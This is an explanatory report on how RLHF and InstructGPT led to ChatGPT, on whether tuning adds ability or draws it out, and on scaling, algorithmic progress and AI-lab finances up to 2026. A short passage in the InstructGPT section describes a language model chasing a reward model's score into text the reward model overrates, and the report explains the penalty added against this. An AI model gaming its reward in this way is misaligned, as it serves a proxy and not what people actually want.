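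In "Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020), OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Besides showing it summaries that people had written, they asked people to choose the better of two summaries and collected 64,832 such comparisons. They used these to train a second model to predict which summary a person would choose, then trained the first model to write summaries that the second rated highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

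People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to Reddit users' own summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better still. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but even after a correction for length, people preferred its summaries to the users' about 65 percent of the time.

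The experiment covered one narrow task, but it showed in 2020 that a fairly small amount of human judgement could improve a model more than a tenfold increase in parameters could. It also showed that the larger of two models trained with human feedback performed better.

### InstructGPT step by step

OpenAI then applied the method to almost anything customers might ask for. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose the roughly 40 contractors they hired, and trained InstructGPT in three stages.

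| Stage | Prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 13,000 | A good answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine answers from the models |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing, because the reward model did the scoring |

Most of the prompts came from customers who had used an earlier version on OpenAI's website. In the imitation stage, GPT-3 learned to predict the contractors' answers the same way it had learned to predict web pages.

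The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. For two answers A and B, the difference in scores stands for a probability:

p(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the reward model estimates that a person would choose A 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' choices more probable. Ranking is an efficient way to collect these choices, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

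In the last stage, the language model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself, this would go wrong. The reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and it has learned from a limited range of answers. A language model that chased the score freely could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty:

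reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the model now gives the answer, p_old is the probability it gave after the imitation stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, for example, an answer that has become a thousand times more likely loses 0.69 points. The model can still change a lot, but only where the gain in score exceeds the penalty.

This training made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. The final model still scored lower than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

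In 85 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3. The figure was 71 percent when GPT-3 was given the winning text from the prompt contest. Contractors even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

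The contractors who judged the outputs had also produced the training data, so they might have preferred InstructGPT because it matched their own style. OpenAI also tested contractors who had produced none of the data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Prompts written for InstructGPT might also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. However, none of the judges were the customers who had written the prompts, and two judges agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time.

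InstructGPT still made silly mistakes, such as accepting a question's false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, then added that there was no hard evidence for any of them.

Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. The imitation stage took 4.9. At the chip speed and rental price used to estimate GPT-3's cost at $4.4 million, the 60 petaflop/s-days would have cost about $73,000, not counting contractors or failed experiments.

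OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to researchers' preference for tasks that a computer can score, such as classifying text or answering factual questions. Such tasks made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers did, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Google had a comparable base model and a good tuning method but no customers sending such requests to a model of this kind, whereas OpenAI's early and rather awkward product had given it a useful record of what people wanted.

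### Does tuning add ability or draw it out?

OpenAI said its procedure "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do. It argued that such a small amount of training could not have taught the model much that was new. If so, the money spent on pretraining had already paid for most of InstructGPT's ability, and people who tried GPT-3 in 2020 had underestimated its abilities.

Later researchers called a stronger form of this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use. The main evidence was that a thousand well-chosen examples could turn a base model into a decent assistant. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a thousand examples.

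The two sides were partly talking past each other, because neither had defined what it means for an ability to be "already there". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure:

C(task, score | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help

The program can contain training examples, changes to parameters or a prompt, all of which count towards its length. If a short program is enough, the model must already hold most of the information the task requires. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length.

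Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and following instructions. On some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, while the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes. They also compared two of the models before and after tuning. The base models could reach strong scores too, but their best scores typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After tuning, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. On this evidence, pretraining supplied the ability and tuning made it much easier to use. A customer who wrote prompts by hand in 2020 was searching for one of those short programs, and a good one might not have existed for a base model.

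Research on reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through problems step by step, suggests something similar. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their tuned versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This method can detect abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

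The tuned models did clearly better with one attempt at each problem, but with enough attempts the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more than its tuned version in 128 attempts. To check whether the base models were making lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved in one school-mathematics test. They found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems.

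Tuning had made good solutions more frequent but had lost some rare ones. Customers would still be right to prefer the tuned model, because they do not want to read 128 answers to find the correct one.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further, and too far, in arguing that no amount of later training can bring out an ability that a model did not acquire in pretraining. Codex went from solving none of its test problems on the first attempt to solving more than a quarter of them, and its pretraining contributed little to the final result. Yue and colleagues themselves found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one, and they limited their conclusion about reinforcement learning to the methods of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond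 what its base model can do when the training problems come in a suitable order.

The wider literature is mixed. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), about two thirds of the studies it cites on mathematics and code mainly emphasise better first attempts, while about a third report that tuned models solved more problems even with many attempts. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's format and style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while its reasoning kept improving with more.

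The amount and kind of tuning probably explain most of the disagreement. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that when training keeps a model close to its starting point, it mostly changes how often the model does things it could already do. This describes InstructGPT well, because its reward included a penalty for moving away from the starting point, but it doesn't describe Codex, which was trained on 100 billion tokens of code. OpenAI's word "unlocks" was therefore about right for InstructGPT, though nobody in 2022 had tested it this way.

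### Did a small tuned model count against scale?

Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without it. They wrote that RLHF had done more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, and that for their customers' tasks, spending more on tuning was better value at the time than training larger models.

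Once OpenAI had paid for GPT-3, fine-tuning was the right use of additional money, because perhaps $73,000 of extra computing could make the model far more useful. The result is much weaker evidence about whether GPT-3 had been worth training, because it compares a tuned small model with an untuned large one. A laboratory deciding what size of model to train would tune it either way. The table adds the comparison between tuned small and tuned large models for three tests. The middle row comes from Minerva, the version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text.

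| Test | Small, tuned | Large, untuned | Large, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval programming problems | 13.2% (300 million) | 0% (12 billion) | 28.8% (12 billion) |
| Competition mathematics | 14.1% (8 billion) | 8.8% (540 billion) | 33.6% (540 billion) |
| Removing offensive words by following feedback | 2.5% (1.3 billion) | 38.5% (175 billion) | 35.6% (175 billion) |

On programming and mathematics, the small tuned model beats the large untuned one, as in OpenAI's result, but the large tuned model scores more than twice as high as the small tuned one. The last row comes from *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), in which a model had to correct a sentence using written comments. There, tuning did not make up for the small model's size. The small model is an InstructGPT of the size that contractors had preferred to GPT-3. It wrote pleasant answers to everyday requests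 but could hardly do this task.

People who believed in scale replied that the benefits of tuning and size multiply. A simple example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a large base model can do 60 percent of the tasks customers bring, but a plain request gets it to use that ability only 30 percent of the time. It then succeeds on 18 percent of tasks. A small tuned model that can do only 20 percent of the tasks, but responds properly 90 percent of the time, also succeeds on 18 percent. With equally good tuning, the large model would succeed on 54 percent. Someone who saw only the tie at 18 percent could easily conclude that size didn't help.

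The measurements support this reply only in part. FLAN supports it best, since tuning helped large models and hurt small ones. In Flan-PaLM, however, the model with 8 billion parameters gained more points than the one with 540 billion, and tuning removed about the same share of each model's errors, 16.6 percent and 18.4 percent respectively. On the task with offensive words, tuning made the largest model slightly worse. It is safer to say that larger models usually remained better than smaller ones after tuning, and that tuning was cheap enough to be worth doing at any size.

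The small model did pose a commercial problem for laboratories with large ones, because it needed less than a hundredth of the computation per token. For simple requests, a rival could offer answers that customers liked at a much lower price. A laboratory with an expensive large model would have to earn its money on tasks that small models could not do.

### Copilot, the API and ChatGPT

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot used a version of OpenAI's Codex to suggest code as programmers typed. GitHub began charging $10 a month for it a year later, so individuals were paying for a language model months before ChatGPT existed. Copilot was good evidence that large models had useful abilities and that a company could sell them. It was weaker evidence that OpenAI would keep the proceeds, because it supplied the model but the customers were GitHub's.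 "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the 2021 paper that introduced Codex, also warned that the benefit might be limited, since software engineers spend much of their day on things other than writing code.

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI made its tuned models the default in its API, the paid service through which other companies' software used its models. Customers had been able to try early versions for a year. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported that customers who tested the tuned models much preferred them to GPT-3, even though the tuned models scored slightly lower on some academic tests. He concluded that such tests may be a poor guide to what businesses want. Tuning removed the most obvious obstacle to turning GPT-3 into a product, but OpenAI did not publish sales figures with the announcement, and Microsoft was still waiting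 that year for proof of revenue.

OpenAI said in a footnote that the models its customers used were trained by a slightly different method from those in the InstructGPT paper. VentureBeat, quoting the data-labelling company Scale, reported that one of the 2022 models, davinci-002, had learned by imitating people's answers and its own highly rated ones, and that its successor in November was a true RLHF model. So for at least part of 2022, OpenAI was selling a model tuned by a simpler method than the one it had become known for. Reinforcement learning may have mattered less to the early business than the paper's fame suggests.

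OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022, using the same methods as for InstructGPT. The main difference was in the data: contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples. ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes. OpenAI warned that it also wrote plausible nonsense, was often too wordy, and might claim not to know an answer but then give it when the question was slightly reworded.

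OpenAI does not seem to have expected what followed. It released ChatGPT for free as a research preview, and Sam Altman described it that day as an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Two board members later testified that they had learned of the release from Twitter. Altman replied that the board had discussed a chat product for months and that the release used existing technology.

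ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In late January 2023, Altman texted Satya Nadella that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most OpenAI's computers could handle, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up, according to messages GeekWire found among the court documents. Nadella had been asking when OpenAI would start to charge. OpenAI introduced a subscription at $20 a month on February 1.

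ChatGPT showed that millions of people who would never have written a few-shot prompt found these abilities useful once they could simply ask. This was the strongest evidence so far that a language model could be a mass product, although until February 2023 it was only evidence of demand for a free one. Investors who had doubted GPT-3 because customers could not get it to do what they wanted now had good reason to reconsider. ChatGPT added almost no evidence that loss would keep falling, since its base model had existed for most of 2022.

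It was still unclear whether OpenAI would keep much of the value. Unlike Copilot's customers, ChatGPT's came directly to OpenAI, but serving each of them used scarce computing power. OpenAI had also published the main steps of its tuning method. DeepMind had already used human feedback to train its own chatbot, Sparrow, which could also search the internet.

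## 2023 to 2026: how the bet has turned out

Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, its researchers predicted the finished model's loss. They had trained much smaller models in the same way, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law plus a constant to the results. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4's final loss was almost exactly what the curve predicted. OpenAI knew this before it released ChatGPT, and outsiders learned it months later.

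### Predicting GPT-4

The forecast for GPT-3 had extended a curve by a factor of about a hundred, and the one for GPT-4 extended it by ten thousand. The GPT-4 forecast was also cheap, because the largest of the small models it relied on would have cost about $30,000 to train. That figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute and the chip prices behind the $4.4 million figure for GPT-3.

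OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, the set of programming problems it had written for Codex, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. Averaged over a group of problems, its negative logarithm fell roughly as a power law:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose that ten times the compute halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If a small model solves a problem in 9 percent of attempts, models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute will solve it in 30, 55 and 74 percent.

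The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because nobody can estimate a larger model's pass rate from small models that always fail. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. This was progress on turning a predicted loss into a predicted score, but it left out the problems that small models can't solve, and solving those is a large part of the reason to pay for a bigger model.

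Results on some tasks still surprised OpenAI. In one, called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 70.0 percent for GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, it scored in the top tenth, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth. The base model did as well on multiple-choice exams as the version tuned with human feedback, so the gain came mainly from pretraining. The first two claims behind the bet, that loss would keep falling and that useful abilities would follow, still held after another large increase in scale.

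OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, compute or data, citing competition and safety. For the next few years, outsiders had to judge the scaling trend mostly from finished products and rumours.

### The slowdown reports of late 2024

Late in 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading believer in scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. Many observers concluded that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains.

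Soon afterwards, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that this was premature, although they had long warned against hype about scaling. They thought the larger runs might have failed for technical reasons, or produced models not enough better than GPT-4 to be worth releasing. They also pointed out that Sutskever had needed to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and that he now ran a start-up that had to persuade investors it could compete with much less money.

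OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures that help show how the bet turned out. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Anthropic published its own losses in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table combines OpenAI's losses, as reported by overfeed.news (*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026) and 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale.

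| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The sceptics were right that loss was falling more slowly from one released model to the next. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It stayed at 0.279 through three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025. This doesn't show that extra compute had stopped lowering the loss, since a laboratory may release a smaller model because it is cheaper to run.

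GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained at a much larger scale, is the better test. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. Pretraining still worked, but by then OpenAI had found a method that worked better.

### Reasoning training and the recovery

o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o and scored 15.5 points higher. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This uses compute in two new places, in the extra training and again whenever a customer asks a question, because a long chain of reasoning takes many more tokens than a short answer.

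In late 2024 the gains looked patchy. Narayanan and colleagues noted that o1 was much better than GPT-4o at mathematics and physics, somewhat better at biology and hardly better at English. They expected further progress to be uneven and to depend more on new methods than on hardware. They also found that, on coding tasks, generating more answers and picking one with a slightly unreliable checker often stopped helping after about 10 attempts, because more attempts also made it more likely that the checker would accept a wrong answer.

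Narayanan and colleagues also had their own benchmark, CORE-Bench, in which an AI agent must rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. The small reasoning model o1-mini scored 24 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38 percent. They suspected that nobody had yet trained reasoning models to use tools, and thought this would be fairly easy to fix. It seems to have been, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20 percent on CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. It also cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

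Broader measures show the same trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on that index in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

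There are two reasons to be cautious about "twice as fast." Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has true units, so a point gained at 170 may not mean the same as a point gained at 130. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time. Still, it is hard to read any of these results as a stall.

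Progress in pretraining then recovered too. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as rare confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving. But the capability index did not speed up nearly as much, so the gain in ability from a given reduction in loss is still unpredictable.

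### Whether this was the original bet

In 2020, some believers in scaling thought that models would keep gaining useful abilities as they grew and were trained to predict more text. This held up through GPT-4, but from 2023 to 2025 it was a poor guide to where the next gains would come from. An investor who ranked OpenAI's models by pretraining loss would have put GPT-4.5 above o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

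Others who believed in scaling meant that models would keep improving with more compute, wherever a laboratory spent it. Reasoning models fit this belief well, and it wasn't invented afterwards to defend the bet. The GPT-3 paper had already said that pure prediction would probably hit limits, and had listed reinforcement learning among the possible additions. But this broader belief is much harder to refute, because nearly every advance in AI uses more compute somewhere, and nobody in 2020 wrote down how much improvement a given amount of compute should produce outside pretraining.

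Pachocki still defends something close to the first version. He writes that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, now puts more weight on what the loss leaves out. He calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Both can be right, since reinforcement learning may achieve more with a better base model. The early believers appear to have been right about the direction of progress, though their explanation of its cause was incomplete.

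### Compute or algorithms?

Compute was also only part of the reason that models improved. According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of the recent growth in abilities. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model that finished training four years earlier. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

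In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more compute. Even so, anyone who expected in 2020 that each new generation would need ten or a hundred times the compute of the last was wrong about these models.

Ho and colleagues tried to measure the two causes separately. They describe a model's ability as

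ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family, which Meta had trained with the same recipe. This gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

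Leading models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year in total. On the central estimate, better methods and data accounted for slightly more than half of that gain, and extra compute for the rest. This split is highly uncertain, and the share due to algorithms could be from about a fifth to nine tenths. Three Llama families gave yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

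In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured progress directly by training small models with different combinations of each year's public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs 3.7 times. Together they made it about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year, far below Ho and colleagues' sixfold. The experiment covered only pretraining and used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so it would miss gains from reasoning training and from anything that helps only at large scale.

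Algorithms whose benefits grow with scale seem to matter a lot. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates of how much compute the transformer saves compared with the older LSTM design. The saving is about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations, 28-fold at 10¹⁷ and, by extrapolation, about 91-fold at the scale of the first transformers. If a laboratory moves from a small LSTM to a large transformer, the gain attributed to the new design therefore depends on the order of counting. It is 6-fold if we count the change of design first, with the rest attributed to compute, and 91-fold if we count the growth in compute first. The two models are the same in both accounts, and the data don't determine which account is correct.

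Engineering also makes it harder to separate algorithmic progress from added compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the work of keeping larger numbers of faster chips busy. A laboratory that succeeds at this appears to have made no algorithmic progress and only bought more compute. Patel and Han likewise think the main achievement of model research was to make larger runs possible.

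Better methods, such as DeepMind's way of dividing compute between model size and training data for Chinchilla, also require chips, because finding them takes experiments. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the amount used in the final training run is now a poor guide to a model's capability. A laboratory that bought chips in 2021 because it believed in larger models could later use them for experiments on other ways to improve its models.

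Progress came from both discoveries and chips, which helped investors more than it supported the theory of scaling. Investors who owned part of a laboratory gained from both, and did not need to know which had contributed more. Anyone who claims to have foreseen the progress of 2026 from the loss curves of 2020 deserves perhaps half the credit.

### Revenue, and who keeps it

Companies can clearly turn these abilities into products that people pay for. In 2022 Microsoft wanted OpenAI to reach $100 million in revenue before it would invest again. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share-sale filing of November 2, 2026 gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, an average of more than $100 million a day.

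Whether the laboratory keeps enough of the money is less clear.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $11.56 billion | $974 million profit |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent between the two quarters, after growing by nearly 150 percent in the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to a $5 billion bill for computing power bought at short notice. Without that bill, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion. But Anthropic sells computing power, so the bill was a cost of its main business, and its suppliers gained more from the extra demand that quarter than it did.

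(The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). This says little about the business. Mowshowitz explains that an $80 billion loss earlier in the year arose because Anthropic's shares had gone up, which forced it to revalue notes that convert into shares. The third-quarter loss probably has a similar cause.)

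In the amended filing, Anthropic also raised its reported commitments, nearly all for computing, to $895.4 billion. About $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The rest includes commitments that the company can cancel or owes only if certain conditions are met, which make up about $213.8 billion of the total. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments.

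Anthropic can pay next year's bills. Mowshowitz reports that it has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so growing from a research group of about 40 people to $17 billion a quarter took only about $10 billion of outside money beyond what customers paid. By that measure the original bet was cheap. The company's commitments are a new bet, nearly ninety times as large, and they depend on customers who can leave for rivals that sell similar models. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic plans to have AI build better AI, and the company warns in its filing that it will lose to its competitors if it fails to do so.

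### The price of a correct forecast

An investor in 2021 had to decide whether large language models could become useful. In 2026 few people who follow the subject doubt that they are, and sellers of shares expect a price that reflects this.

Investors who bought Anthropic shares after its first week on the stock market had far better evidence than those who invested in 2021, but they may have made a worse investment. The company was then worth about $1.6 trillion, or roughly 24 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. If success would make it worth $4 trillion and failure would make it worth nothing, a buyer at that price would need a 40 percent chance of success to break even, and near certainty to earn 20 percent a year for five years. For the imaginary buyer of the whole first round in 2021, a chance of about one in eighty that the company would reach only $100 billion would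 have justified the price.

Investors in 2021 could be vague about profit margins, because almost any large success would have made up for the mistake. Anyone buying in 2026 needs Anthropic's revenue to keep growing fast enough to cover its computing contracts, and needs the company to keep a good part of that revenue as profit. Better models don't guarantee either. By November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored nearly 7 points above its best public one, according to 机器之心, and had not released it. Dario Amodei had also announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. This may well be wise, but it shows that a laboratory doesn't necessarily sell the best model it can build.

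The PHLX index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported that December, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models during those weeks. Reuters found that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. An investor who bought chip shares at the start of October because they expected AI to improve was right about AI but had lost a quarter of their money by December. Two months is too short to prove that the October price was wrong.
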